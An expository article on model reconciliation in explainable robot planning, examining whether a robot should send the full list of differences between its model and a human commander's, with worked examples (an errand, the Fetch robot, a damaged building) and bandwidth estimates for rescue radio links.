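# Explaining a robot's plan by sending its whole model: why it works and what it costs

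## Two models of one task: the robot's and the human's

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out in advance a sequence of actions that will bring a robot or another machine to its goal. The program uses a model of the task that describes the starting state, the goal, and what each available action requires, changes and costs. A person working with the robot also has a model of the task, often an older or simpler one. When the two models differ, the best plan according to the robot's model can seem wasteful or even impossible to the person.

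Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Zhang and Kambhampati (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, proposed that the robot should explain such a plan by correcting the person's model until the plan makes sense in it. They named this process model reconciliation. Sending a list of every difference between the two models is sure to achieve it. In a 2019 study with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues called that list a trivial solution. They wrote that it may be too large for a poor communication link, and that its irrelevant detail may add to the person's cognitive load and reduce their situational awareness. Judging that objection requires some terms from planning and a few from psychology.

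### Planning models and optimal plans

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) builds a planning model from a set of facts that can be true or false, a starting state, a goal, a set of actions and a cost for each action. A state lists the facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact not listed counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must all be true before it can run, and effects, which make some facts true and others false.

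Take an errand. Someone at home wants milk, and there are two ways to the shop.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through the park | at home; park gate open | at the shop; no longer at home | 10 minutes |
| Walk by the road | at home | at the shop; no longer at home | 15 minutes |
| Buy milk | at the shop | has milk | 2 minutes |

The starting state contains "at home" and, on most days, "park gate open". The goal is "has milk".

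A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if running the actions in order from the starting state ends in a state where the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost. If the gate is open, walking through the park and buying milk is optimal because it takes 12 minutes, while going by the road takes 17. If the gate is locked, the walk through the park has an unmet precondition, so the 17-minute plan becomes optimal even though nothing about the road has changed. A plan is therefore optimal only relative to a model, and whether it is optimal can depend on a fact about an action it never uses.

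An action *a* can run in a state *s* if the state contains all the action's preconditions, written pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. Running it removes the facts that the action makes false, then adds the facts that it makes true, which produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). Researchers usually write such models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998, mainly for a planning competition.

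Now suppose the gate is locked. A flatmate who does not know this watches from the window as the shopper sets off along the road. In the flatmate's model a 12-minute plan exists, so the 17-minute plan looks foolish. The flatmate's reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the gate is open.

### A robot in a damaged building

The usual example in this research has a robot inside a building after a disaster and a human commander outside. The robot scouts places that are too dangerous for people and reports back. The commander runs the whole operation, gives the robot high-level tasks and often leaves it to work out the route. Both start with the same blueprint, but only the robot can see how the building has changed. Collapsed walls have opened passages that aren't on the blueprint, and rubble has blocked corridors that the blueprint shows as clear.

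Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) work through one such case in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. The robot has to reach a particular spot, and its best route runs along the bottom of the map, through a passage that the commander's map shows as blocked. The commander expects it to take a corridor that has since filled with rubble. To the commander, the robot seems to be heading for a dead end and ignoring a clear corridor. The robot can justify its route by reporting that the bottom passage is open. Once the commander adds that fact, the robot's route is the best one on both maps.

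After this message, the commander's map still wrongly shows the rubble-filled corridor as passable. This error doesn't weaken the explanation, but it could matter a good deal to someone about to send a second team that way.

The mismatch can also resemble the flatmate's. If the robot makes a long detour around fresh rubble that the commander doesn't know about, the route seems workable but needlessly long to the commander, so the robot should report the rubble.

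Chakraborti and colleagues gave several reasons for using this setting in their 2019 experiments. People with no training can read a floor plan much more easily than, say, a logistics problem. The shared blueprint also gives the robot a fair idea of what the commander believes, though this advantage presumably fades as the commander hears from other people on the scene. The researchers could also confine the differences between the two models to the map, which in planning terms is the starting state. They did this for convenience, as their method treats every kind of difference alike, including a lost ability or a new goal.

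Differences in how the two models define actions can be just as confusing. Chakraborti and colleagues opened the 2017 paper with Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. A person who does not know about this precondition sees the robot repeatedly fold itself up for no apparent reason.

### Explanation as model reconciliation

Long before 2017, planning researchers had built programs that explain their plans, mostly by showing that a plan was correct or giving the reasons for it in terms of the program's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues called this kind of explanation a soliloquy. It helps a developer who is debugging the system and knows how it works. It does little for the flatmate, who could hear proof that the road leads to the shop and that the shop sells milk and still wonder about the park. A robot in the damaged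 building could prove that its route is the shortest on its own map, but a commander holding the old blueprint would have no reason to accept that map.

Model reconciliation starts from the other person's premises. Write M_R for the robot's model and M_H for the human's model, *C*(π, M) for the cost of a plan π in a model M, and *C*\*(M) for the cost of an optimal plan in M. A plan that does not reach the goal in a model has infinite cost there. The need for an explanation arises when

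*C*(π, M_R) = *C*\*(M_R), but *C*(π, M_H) > *C*\*(M_H).

The robot then looks for a set of corrections E such that, in the corrected model M′ = M_H + E,

*C*(π, M′) = *C*\*(M′).

In the flatmate's model of the errand, the road plan takes 17 minutes and the best plan takes 12. The single correction "the gate is locked" raises the best time to 17, so the flatmate can no longer think of a faster plan. Every correction must move the human's model towards the robot's, so the robot may not justify its plan by making up a flood in the park.

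The "human's model" is the robot's estimate of what the person believes the robot's model to be. Sreedharan and colleagues note that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head". The estimate also differs from the model the person would use to plan their own movements, since a commander may know that the robot fits through a gap that would stop a firefighter. The basic theory assumes the robot already has this estimate, complete and in the same format as its own model. The 2017 paper acknowledges that in practice the robot would have to learn it.

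The basic theory's second assumption is that a person given a model can find the optimal plan as reliably as the planner can. People often cannot, so a plan may puzzle someone whose model is accurate. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of the field, treats this as a separate problem with its own remedies. A planner can trace how each action sets up a later one, show that the alternative the person had in mind has a higher cost, or present a simplified version of the task. None of these corrects a false belief about the world, and correcting beliefs does not help someone who cannot work through the possible plans. The assumption seems fair enough for a floor plan with a handful of corridors, but much weaker for a long plan with many interacting steps.

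Reconciliation also aims to bring the person into agreement with the robot, whether or not the robot is right. Sreedharan and colleagues note that the robot's model need not be correct and that the robot can explain only from what it has. Recent work addresses the opposite case, in which the person is right. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. A user might ask why the arm cannot grasp a "greenish cup". A language model checks the question against the robot's records, finds no green mug among the objects the robot has currently located, and tells the user so. If the user objects, the system either suggests moving the wheelchair for a better view or adds the mug to the robot's model. The design does not require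 a complete human's model, which Besch and colleagues consider unrealistic in assistive robotics because users cannot be expected to spell out everything they believe. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review from October, still describes the problem as bringing the human's model closer to the robot's with minimal changes.

A robot's one other option is to drop its own best plan and follow the one the person expects. That plan can be less efficient, and in the damaged building it may be impossible because rubble fills the expected corridor.

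### Contrastive, selective and social

The case for reconciliation draws on research into how people explain things to one another. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Planning researchers took three properties from his review.

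Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and Miller calls the other thing the foil. The flatmate's question is really "why the road and not the park?" Explanations are also selective: people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and an explainer picks one or two causes out of a possibly endless number. Finally, they are social, in that they pass knowledge from one person to another and depend on what the explainer thinks the listener already believes. (Miller had a fourth finding, that citing probabilities persuades people less than citing causes. It has little to bite on here, since the planning models in question contain no probabilities.)

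Sreedharan and colleagues match each property to a part of their method. Requiring the plan to be optimal in the corrected model makes the explanation contrastive, because the plan is then at least as good as every foil the person could raise, stated or not. Starting from the human's model makes it social, and sending the fewest corrections needed makes it selective. They wrote that, to their knowledge, no other method of explaining plans had all three properties.

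The first two matches are convincing, but the third, selectivity, is looser. Miller describes people choosing causes under particular cognitive biases, whereas a program that minimises the number of corrections produces short explanations without reproducing those biases. Still, the full list of differences fails on selectivity. It takes account of the human's model and leaves the robot's plan optimal, so it is both social and contrastive, but it includes every difference. The 2019 objections are, in effect, claims about the problems caused by not selecting.

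### Bandwidth, situational awareness and cognitive load

Bandwidth is the maximum amount of data a communication link can carry per second. When a robot has less bandwidth, the same message takes longer to reach the commander.

In 1995, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined situational awareness as perceiving what is in one's surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what it will do in the near future. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a 2026 review, describes this three-level account as the dominant one in fields from aviation to human–robot interaction. Maintaining situational awareness in a changing setting requires continually updating one's understanding. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* stresses this for people who supervise machines from a distance, and a commander with an outdated blueprint is in much the same position.

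Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory. According to the theory, as *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?* summarises it, learning and performance suffer when that demand exceeds working memory's limited capacity. Filtering out irrelevant information adds to the load, and *Transforming clinical reasoning* gives the example of a clinician who spends effort ignoring details of a patient's history that have no bearing on the case.

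## Building the full message and why it always works

To list every difference between two planning models, a robot needs both in a form it can compare item by item. In their 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues defined a mapping for this, Γ (gamma), which rewrites a planning model as a set of short statements.

### A model as a set of statements

Each part of a model has its own kind of statement. The errand for milk supplies an example of each.

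| Part of the model | Form of the statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | init-has-*f* | init-has-park-gate-open |
| Goal | goal-has-*f* | goal-has-milk |
| Precondition of an action | *a*-has-precondition-*f* | walk-through-park-has-precondition-park-gate-open |
| Fact that an action makes true | *a*-has-add-effect-*f* | buy-milk-has-add-effect-milk |
| Fact that an action makes false | *a*-has-del-effect-*f* | walk-by-road-has-del-effect-at-home |
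| Cost of an action | *a*-has-cost-*c* | walk-by-road-has-cost-15 |

The set Γ(M) contains every such statement that holds for the model M. A locked gate has no statement of its own, because any fact missing from the starting state counts as false. So "init-has-park-gate-open" is in the flatmate's set but not the shopper's.

If a statement is in the robot's set but not in the human's, the person has to add it. If it is in the human's set but not in the robot's, the person has to drop it. Both kinds together make up the symmetric difference of the two sets, written with the symbol Δ:

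Γ(M_R) Δ Γ(M_H) = (Γ(M_R) \ Γ(M_H)) ∪ (Γ(M_H) \ Γ(M_R)).

This is the full model difference. When sent as an explanation, it is called a model patch explanation (MPE). For the errand, it contains one item, which removes the open gate from the flatmate's model.

The message can contain more items than there are disagreements. Suppose the flatmate also thought the road took 20 minutes. That one mistake would add two items to the message, one to remove the cost of 20 and one to add the cost of 15.

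### Three facts about the Fetch robot

A fuller example is the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving. Its task is to carry a block from one location to another. Both models have the same goal and the same starting state, with the robot and the block at the first location and the robot's hand empty. They differ in two of the actions.

| Action | Robot's model | Human's model |
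|---|---|---|
| Move | needs the robot at the departure point, its arm tucked and its body crouched | needs only the robot at the departure point |
| Tuck | tucks the arm and also crouches | tucks the arm |
| Crouch | crouches | crouches |

When the real robot tucks its arm, it also crouches, because its torso has to come down for the arm to rest on the base. The robot's best plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. In the human's model, the plan would work without the tuck, so the tuck looks like wasted effort.

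The full difference contains three statements, all of them additions:

- move-has-precondition-hand-tucked
- move-has-precondition-crouched
- tuck-has-add-effect-crouched

With all three, the person can see that moving requires two conditions and that a single tuck satisfies both. No plan with fewer than four steps remains valid.

The count of three depends on how the modeller writes the actions. The table describes "move" once, for any pair of locations, but planners often expand this into a separate action for every pair. Chakraborti and colleagues do so in their printed example, where they attach the missing precondition to the move from location 1 to location 2. With ten locations there would be 90 such moves, each missing two preconditions, and the full difference would have 181 items, though a person would still count three things to learn. The researchers used the compact form in their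 experiments. Anyone reporting the size of a full difference needs to specify which form they used.

Whether a difference between models counts as a wrong fact about the world or a wrong belief about actions also depends partly on how someone writes the models. Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, prove that two models with the same facts and action names can always be rewritten so that they differ only in their starting states. The rewrite adds a switch for each disputed part. For example, moving would require a tucked arm only if the starting state contained the fact "tucking rule on", which would appear only in the robot's model. Studies that use only differences in a map therefore lose no mathematical generality, though a person may find a blocked corridor easier to understand than a new rule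 about how a robot moves.

### Why the full difference is always complete

An explanation is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the human's model once the human has made the corrections. The full difference between the two models is always a complete explanation, and the proof takes four steps. In the proof, *R* stands for Γ(M_R) and *H* for Γ(M_H).

1. The person drops everything in *H* \ *R*, which leaves *H* ∩ *R*, the statements that the two models share.
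2. The person adds everything in *R* \ *H*. The result is (*H* ∩ *R*) ∪ (*R* \ *H*), which is *R*.
3. Only one model corresponds to the set *R*, so the corrected model M′ is the robot's model M_R.
4. The robot's plan π is optimal in M_R by assumption, so *C*(π, M′) = *C*\*(M′).

The third step would fail if two different models could produce the same set. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, rule this out for models that share their facts and action names and in which every action has the same cost. In that setting, models and sets correspond one to one. They conclude that a program can decide in constant time whether a valid explanation exists, because the answer is always yes. Producing the full difference takes time proportional to the size of the models.

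Since no differences remain after the corrections, no further true correction can make the plan look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues wanted an explanation to be complete, stay complete, be easy to compute, and be concise. By their account, the full difference meets every requirement except conciseness.

Building the full message is "trivial" in the mathematician's sense because the formula for the full difference does not include the plan π. The robot does not have to search through candidate messages, test whether the plan is optimal in a partly corrected model, or judge which differences are relevant to the plan. Finding the shortest message that still works requires this kind of search, so it is much harder to compute.

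An advantage of sending the full message is that the robot can't misjudge what is relevant, because it never has to decide. The same message also explains every other plan that is optimal in the robot's model, so the commander in the damaged building would need no further explanation until the robot discovered something new, which might happen soon if the building is still collapsing.

### Three costs without measurements

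At first, the only objection to sending the full model difference was its length. The 2017 paper argued that a larger explanation is harder for a person to work into their thinking, and referred to "dumping the entire model difference on the human".

In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) wrote that teammates can share an understanding of a task without synchronising all their information, and that sharing only what is necessary is more practical because people's capacity is limited. They also warned that badly designed autonomy could increase a person's cognitive load and so cause a loss of situational awareness. In their imagined rescue, two robots arrange to lend each other equipment and don't tell one of the human searchers because that searcher is already busy.

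Chakraborti and colleagues first called the full difference trivial and listed its three drawbacks in a 2018 preprint, an early version of the 2019 study. They traced the two drawbacks that affect the person to "too much information that is not relevant to the plan being explained". They kept the passage in 2019 with light editing, changing "minimum bandwidth" to "reduced communication bandwidth".

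As stated, the three costs are reasonable predictions, but neither version gives a measurement of any of them or cites one in that passage. The experiments recorded which explanations people wrote, how often they asked for one, whether they then judged the plan correctly, and how much they agreed with statements about the explanations. The researchers did not limit the capacity of a link, test situational awareness, or measure cognitive load.

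The load on the radio link depends on the total size of the message, whether or not its contents matter. According to the passage, the two problems for the person come from irrelevant content. A long message containing only relevant corrections could therefore overload the radio without the rest of the objection applying, though it might still tire the person reading it. None of the three problems looks serious for Fetch, which has only three short statements to send.

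### The whole model is a different message

A robot could also send its whole model, Γ(M_R), and leave the person to work out what is new. This requires no knowledge of the person, whereas to send the whole difference the robot must already know Γ(M_H).

The whole difference is also smaller than the whole model. Leaving aside action costs and the actions for picking up and putting down the block, the robot's model of the Fetch task contains twelve statements: eight about moving, tucking and crouching, three about the starting state and one about the goal. The person already has nine of them, so the whole difference contains only the other three. A person sent the whole model would have to pick those three out from the nine they already have.

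In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) describe a new warehouse employee who cannot understand why a robot sometimes leaves its delivery route to visit a docking station. The robot may be recharging, or it may be carrying a box labeled fragile that needs a quality check there. A robot that does not know what the employee is missing could send its whole model, but they write that this "could easily overwhelm the user" and consider it unnecessary and impractical for most realistic tasks.

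Explaining only the puzzling action can fail. An employee who learns that the station recharges the robot will still be puzzled if they believe the battery is full.

These objections to sending the whole model do not necessarily apply to sending the whole difference. For an experienced employee with one outdated belief, the whole model would be very long, but the difference would contain only one item. The difference can be longer than the model if the person has many false beliefs, because removing each one takes a separate item. If the person's model is empty, the two messages are identical. Sreedharan and colleagues interpret LIME, a method for explaining individual outputs of machine-learning systems, as an example of this case because it assumes that the person starts with no model.

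The two messages also correct false beliefs in different ways. The whole difference includes an explicit instruction to drop the belief that the gate is open. The whole model would contain no line about a locked gate, so the flatmate would have to know that the list was exhaustive and notice that it had no line saying the gate was open.

### What the proof takes for granted

The four-step proof represents the person as a set of statements that changes exactly as the message specifies. That is fine in a proof about models, but a guarantee about people needs several more assumptions.

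The robot and the person need a shared vocabulary. If the robot's word is "crouched" and the person calls the same posture "torso down", comparing their models will show differences where they actually agree. The person may also not know what to do with a correction about crouching. In their 2022 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues require identical action names, reasoning that an observer may misunderstand an action but knows which one they are watching. For facts, they pool the two vocabularies. In the 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues handle an action missing from one model by adding a dummy version whose preconditions can never be satisfied.

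These devices make the two sets comparable, but they don't explain what a new word means. The 2021 paper acknowledges that ignoring differences in expertise can cause confusion and information overload, and notes that doctors explain things differently to colleagues and to patients. Current systems still rely on the assumption. For example, the wheelchair-mounted arm described by Besch and colleagues needs symbols that make sense in English, so it stores an object under a name like "cup_green_id34" and not "object_blob".

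The robot builds the message from the differences between its own model and its estimate of the person's model, so it needs to know what the person believes. If it wrongly assumes that the person already knows something, it leaves that item out. If the person has a false belief that the robot doesn't know about, the message won't correct it. For example, a flatmate who hears that the gate is locked, but wrongly thinks a bus is running, will still ask why the shopper didn't take the bus. Either mistake can leave the robot's plan looking worse than some alternative, which makes the message incomplete.

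Unnecessary corrections do less damage than missing ones. If the robot tells the person something they already know, or asks them to drop a belief they never held, the corrected model is still right. But Sreedharan and colleagues note that redundant corrections can annoy people and may reduce their trust in the robot.

A robot with no estimate of the person's model can learn about it by talking to them, but it may never find out whether it has covered every difference between their models. *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) gives an example with toy blocks. Block *a* sits on block *b*, and the goal is to have *b* on *a*. The robot needs four steps, but the person thinks one is enough. The robot points out that it must be holding *b* before it can stack it. The person then suggests a two-step plan, and the robot replies that it cannot pick up *b* while something is on top of it.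 The person now agrees that four steps are necessary, and the conversation ends. The person's model still lacks a precondition for unstacking blocks, but the robot has not learned this from the exchange. The gap is discovered only when they discuss a different arrangement of blocks. Even this result depends on perfect communication and on both sides telling the truth.

*Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) criticizes most earlier work for expecting people to understand an explanation however much information it contains. The proof has the same weakness, because it only covers a person who takes in every correction. Suppose the person takes in both new requirements for moving Fetch but misses the fact that tucking also crouches. Before the message, the robot's plan seemed to include an unnecessary step. Now it seems impossible, because the robot apparently sets off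 without crouching. A person who takes in two-thirds of the message may therefore be worse off than one who never received it. The same harm could occur if a dropped radio packet removes part of the message.

The person also has to accept the corrections. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) assumes that the explaining system's knowledge is correct and complete, and that only the person's can contain errors or gaps. The completeness proof doesn't need that assumption, so a mistaken robot sends its mistakes too. This can help a commander who knows better, because they may spot the error in a complete list of the robot's beliefs, while a shorter message might omit the item that reveals it.

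A complete explanation leaves no better plan to find, but a person who can't plan as well as the robot may have no way to check this. Two people looking at the same scrambled Rubik's cube agree on the starting state, the goal and every possible turn. Their models are identical, so neither has anything to send, yet hardly anyone could confirm that a proposed solution was the shortest.

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption by accepting any plan whose cost is close enough to the best, or by comparing the plan with a limited number of good alternatives. The full difference passes both tests because it makes the robot's plan exactly optimal. In their 2024 book, they concede that people are not perfectly rational but say studies have still found the explanations useful in many situations.

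A small sign of the problem appeared in the 2018 experiments, where participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's plan was already the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to a scoring system that rewarded caution and partly to the mental effort of checking a plan, since people are not optimal planners.

In the planning models used so far, an action always has the same effect. Sreedharan and colleagues also consider tasks in which the effect can vary. Their warehouse robot has a one-in-four chance of slipping and staying where it is when it crosses certain parts of the floor. If the robot is explaining its policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, sending every parameter of its model always gives a complete explanation. That may not be enough to explain a particular run that someone has just watched,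 because the researchers count a run as explained only if its probability under the corrected model is above some small threshold. Five slips in a row have a probability of about one in a thousand, so an employee who knew the robot's entire model would still have reason to be surprised.

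## Estimating what the message costs the radio link

Ignoring delays, the time to send a message is its size in bits divided by the link's rate in bits per second. Chakraborti and colleagues gave neither figure when they raised their bandwidth objection, but both are easy to estimate.

### Ten corrections in 100 bits

Suppose the robot and the commander's computer store the same numbered list of *N* statements that might be true of the task. To correct one, the robot sends its number, and the computer reverses whether that statement is marked true or false. Each number takes about log₂ *N* bits, so *k* corrections take about *k* × log₂ *N* bits.

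With *N* = 1,000, each number takes about 10 bits, so a full difference of ten corrections takes about 100 bits and a shortened explanation with two corrections takes about 20. A longer list adds little to the message, since even a million statements would need only 20 bits per correction. Switching a value requires the robot to know which value the computer currently stores. If the robot might be wrong about that, it can add one bit per correction to state the true value.

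The message also has a maximum size of 1,000 bits, however badly the models disagree. Once more than 100 of the 1,000 statements need correcting, sending one bit for every statement in order takes fewer bits than listing the corrections. This amounts to sending the robot's whole model.

If a falling wall opens a gap, the robot can send the gap's position, even though nobody could have listed that gap in advance. A floor 100 metres square contains 250,000 squares 20 centimetres wide, so 18 bits are enough to identify any one of them. A rectangular patch of rubble takes 36 bits, 18 for each of two opposite corners.

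A robot without a shared list can send the statements as text. Fetch's three corrections total 91 characters, or 728 bits at 8 bits per character. Ten statements of similar length take about 2,400 bits. Fetch's difference takes roughly 58,000 bits when written as 181 items, with a separate "move" for each pair of locations.

Networks also add data to each packet to help deliver and reassemble messages. *Heterogeneous Ground-Air Autonomous Vehicle Networking in Austere Environments* (Biggie and McGuire, 2022) describes a system that reserves 100 bytes (800 bits) of every packet for this. With that overhead, ten coded corrections take about 900 bits and two take about 820, so cutting the explanation by 80% shortens the transmission by about 9%.

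### Maps, point clouds and learned models

Other kinds of model are much larger. *Communication-aware Hierarchical Map Compression of Time-Varying Environments for Mobile Robots* (2025) calculates a map's size by multiplying the number of cells by the bits per cell. With one bit to mark each cell as blocked or clear, the floor described above takes 250,000 bits. A 3D version 10 metres high, made of 20-centimetre cubes, takes 12.5 million bits.

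A point cloud lists the points where a robot's laser scanner or depth camera has detected a surface. *Maplets* (2020) gives a size of about 2 megabytes, or 16 million bits, for the dense point-cloud maps from a simulated indoor space.

A robot might instead plan with a learned model, a neural network that predicts what its actions will do. A network with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 16 billion bits, or 160 million times as much as the ten coded corrections. (Whether a person could make any sense of it is a separate problem.)

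### How slow rescue links are

The best-documented slow link comes from the Robotics Challenge Finals, held in June 2015 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. While a robot was indoors, its operators had one connection that was always on but carried only 9,600 bits per second. A second link, from the robot to the operators, carried 300 million bits per second, but only in one-second bursts between blackouts of up to 30 seconds. *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, by IWL, the company that supplied the network equipment, explains that DARPA wanted to discourage remote control. The 9,600 figure is therefore a test condition, not a measurement from a disaster.

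In DARPA's later Subterranean Challenge, one person supervised a team of robots exploring mines, tunnels and caves, where rock and concrete blocked radio signals. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) lists three radios that one team used. Short-range Wi-Fi carried 50 Mbit/s. A mid-range mesh, in which radios relay each other's data, carried 1 Mbit/s, enough for poor video and basic maps. Small long-range modules called Motes sent positions, robot status and possible finds at 432 bits per second. Biggie and McGuire's mesh reached about 10 Mbit/s. *ACHORD* (Saboia, Clark and colleagues, 2022) reports peaks of 12 to 20 Mbit/s from another team's robots to the base.

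Recent field reports describe similar conditions. In *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments*, Lajoie, Soma and colleagues (2026) measured 5 to 20 Mbit/s between robots on simulated Martian terrain, with connections usually failing beyond about 40 metres. They kept the standard antennas to make the test harder. In *ASAP-MO*, Vannini, Dubois and colleagues (2025) switched to a lower radio frequency during a mock nuclear inspection. It passed through walls better but carried less data. It worked well for small messages such as speed commands, but images and point clouds got through only when nothing stood between the radios.

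*Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency deployment after a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024. A robot had to open a valve beside a reactor containing explosive gas while its operators stayed more than 200 metres away. Only the manufacturer's low-bandwidth radio, with two relays on nearby roofs, could cover the distance. It carried basic video and control signals. The team left off its laser scanner and research software, partly for lack of bandwidth and partly because the manufacturer's system was closed to outside data. The paper gives no bit rate, but a radio that can carry live video has ample room for ten corrections. The closed system would have been a bigger obstacle to sending an explanation than the bandwidth.

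The following sending times ignore packet overhead and assume that the message has the link to itself.

| Message | Size in bits | 432 bit/s | 9,600 bit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coded corrections | 20 | 0.05 s | 0.002 s | under 0.001 s | under 0.001 s |
| Ten coded corrections | 100 | 0.2 s | 0.01 s | under 0.001 s | under 0.001 s |
| Ten corrections as text | 2,400 | 6 s | 0.25 s | 0.002 s | under 0.001 s |
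| Floor plan in 20 cm squares | 250,000 | 10 min | 26 s | 0.25 s | 0.03 s |
| Dense point cloud | 16 million | 10 hours | 28 min | 16 s | 1.6 s |
| Learned model | 16 billion | 429 days | 19 days | 4.4 hours | 27 min |

The radio link is fast enough for the planning models that the objection was about, except perhaps when a wordy format is sent over the slowest radio. Sending two corrections instead of ten saves less than a hundredth of a second at 9,600 bits per second, and less than a fifth of a second on a Mote. Fetch's 181 items would take a Mote more than two minutes to send as text, but only about four seconds as numbers from a shared list of 1,000. The objection holds for dense 3D maps on the slower links, and for large learned models on almost any link a rescue team is likely to have.

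Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, suggested that a robot in a collapsed building, or a rover on Mars, might have so little bandwidth that it should follow the plan people expect instead of explaining a better one. With a symbolic model, this looks like a bad trade, because even a one-second detour takes longer than sending ten coded corrections over any of the links in the table.

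### Delay, outages and other traffic

Latency is the delay before data arrives, regardless of how much is sent. *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (2023) reports that in DARPA's 2013 trials, the link carried 1 million bits per second with a 50-millisecond delay in good minutes, and 100,000 bits per second with a 500-millisecond delay in bad ones. In both cases, a message of 50,000 bits, or 5,000 coded corrections, takes as long to send as the delay itself. Below that size, shortening the message does little to make it arrive sooner.

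Latency can even favour the longer message. If the robot sends only two corrections and the commander then asks about a second plan, the answer requires another round trip, which sending the full difference could have avoided. Lajoie and colleagues measured round trips of 100 to 400 milliseconds, a delay that hardly matters, but a round trip to Mars takes minutes.

A radio outage delays a message with ten corrections no longer than a message with two. In four runs by Saboia and colleagues, the longest outage ranged from 49 seconds to almost 18 minutes. Their robots went back towards a good signal once more than 300 kilobytes of data had built up, about 24,000 times the size of ten coded corrections.

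Size matters more when the link returns only in brief bursts. At the 2015 Finals, some teams fit a complete set of camera and 3D data into a third of a second of transmission and sent three sets every second, hoping that one would land inside a burst. At 300 Mbit/s, the 2-megabyte point cloud takes about 0.05 seconds to send, so the operators could receive it within about half a minute, compared with 28 minutes on the slow line. The learned model would need 54 bursts, or a little under half an hour if every blackout lasted the full 30 seconds.

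In Biggie and McGuire's system, each packet holds 1,400 bytes of content. Ten corrections fit into one packet even when written as text, so they arrive together or not at all. The point cloud needs about 1,430 packets. The system resends lost packets and eventually discards a message that stays incomplete, so the commander would not receive a partial explanation.

An explanation also has to share the link. *NimbRo Rescue* (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018) lists what the team's robot sent over the 9,600-bit line at the Finals. It used 7,602 bits each second, including 6,000 for a single camera image of 160 by 120 pixels, which left about 2,000 for packet overhead and anything else. Ten coded corrections would fit alongside the next image, but ten sent as text would have to be spread over more than a second or displace part of an image. Some teams kept the slow line nearly empty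 so that they could tell the robot to start sending the moment a burst began, and a floor plan would have blocked it for 26 seconds.

Video still makes up much of the traffic on faster links. Images accounted for 51.6 of the 125.2 megabytes that Biggie and McGuire's base station received during their one-hour final run. A robot built to give its operator the sense of being there needs far more bandwidth. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) reports 14.7 Mbit/s for the main cameras alone, more than Biggie and McGuire's entire mesh could carry.

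Biggie and McGuire ranked the types of data competing for the radio link. In earlier tests, large maps had delayed position data and reports of objects found, so they gave maps lower priority than either and put video last. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) likewise found that the order of transmission mattered more as the amount of data grew. Ten corrections could go near the top of such a ranking without noticeably delaying other data.

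### Sending only the changes

Before the final, Biggie and McGuire's robots sent their whole maps. The two researchers estimated that doing this once a second would have required 5.4 gigabytes. Over a one-hour run, that averages 12 Mbit/s, more than their mesh network could carry. They switched to "differential maps", in which a robot sends each newly mapped section once and the receiver joins the sections together. In the final, the base received 125.2 megabytes, including video, which is less than a fortieth of the earlier estimate.

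A differential map closely resembles a full model difference. It contains everything the robot has mapped that the base does not yet have, whether or not it is relevant to the current plan. In this case, sending the full difference reduced the load on an overloaded link.

Compression reduces the load further. *Towards Collaborative Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2021), a survey of how robots build maps together, reports that most current methods compress or reduce their data before sending it. An octree, for example, stores a large uniform region as one big cell instead of many small ones. *Distributed Optimization with Consensus Constraint for Multi-Robot Semantic Octree Mapping* (2024) reports that this cut the data sent in its simulation by a factor of more than four. *A Robust, Task-Agnostic and Fully-Scalable Voxel Mapping System for Large Scale Environments* (2024) reports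 an average saving of 97.3% from sharing map data instead of raw sensor data, with no loss of resolution. The remaining data still took 57 to 131.5 kilobytes per second, and even the lowest rate is about 47 times what the 9,600-bit-per-second line can carry.

Larger cells also save space, but they can erase information that an explanation needs. With one-metre cubes, the 3D floor shrinks from 12.5 million cells to 100,000, but a narrow gap may disappear. *SphereMap* (2023) compares a one-metre octree with a map that stores open spaces as simple shapes and records which ones connect. The second map was smaller and kept the connections, which a commander needs to judge a route. Drones in the Subterranean Challenge exchanged maps of this kind because, according to *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022), sharing all their detailed maps would have put a heavy load on the network.

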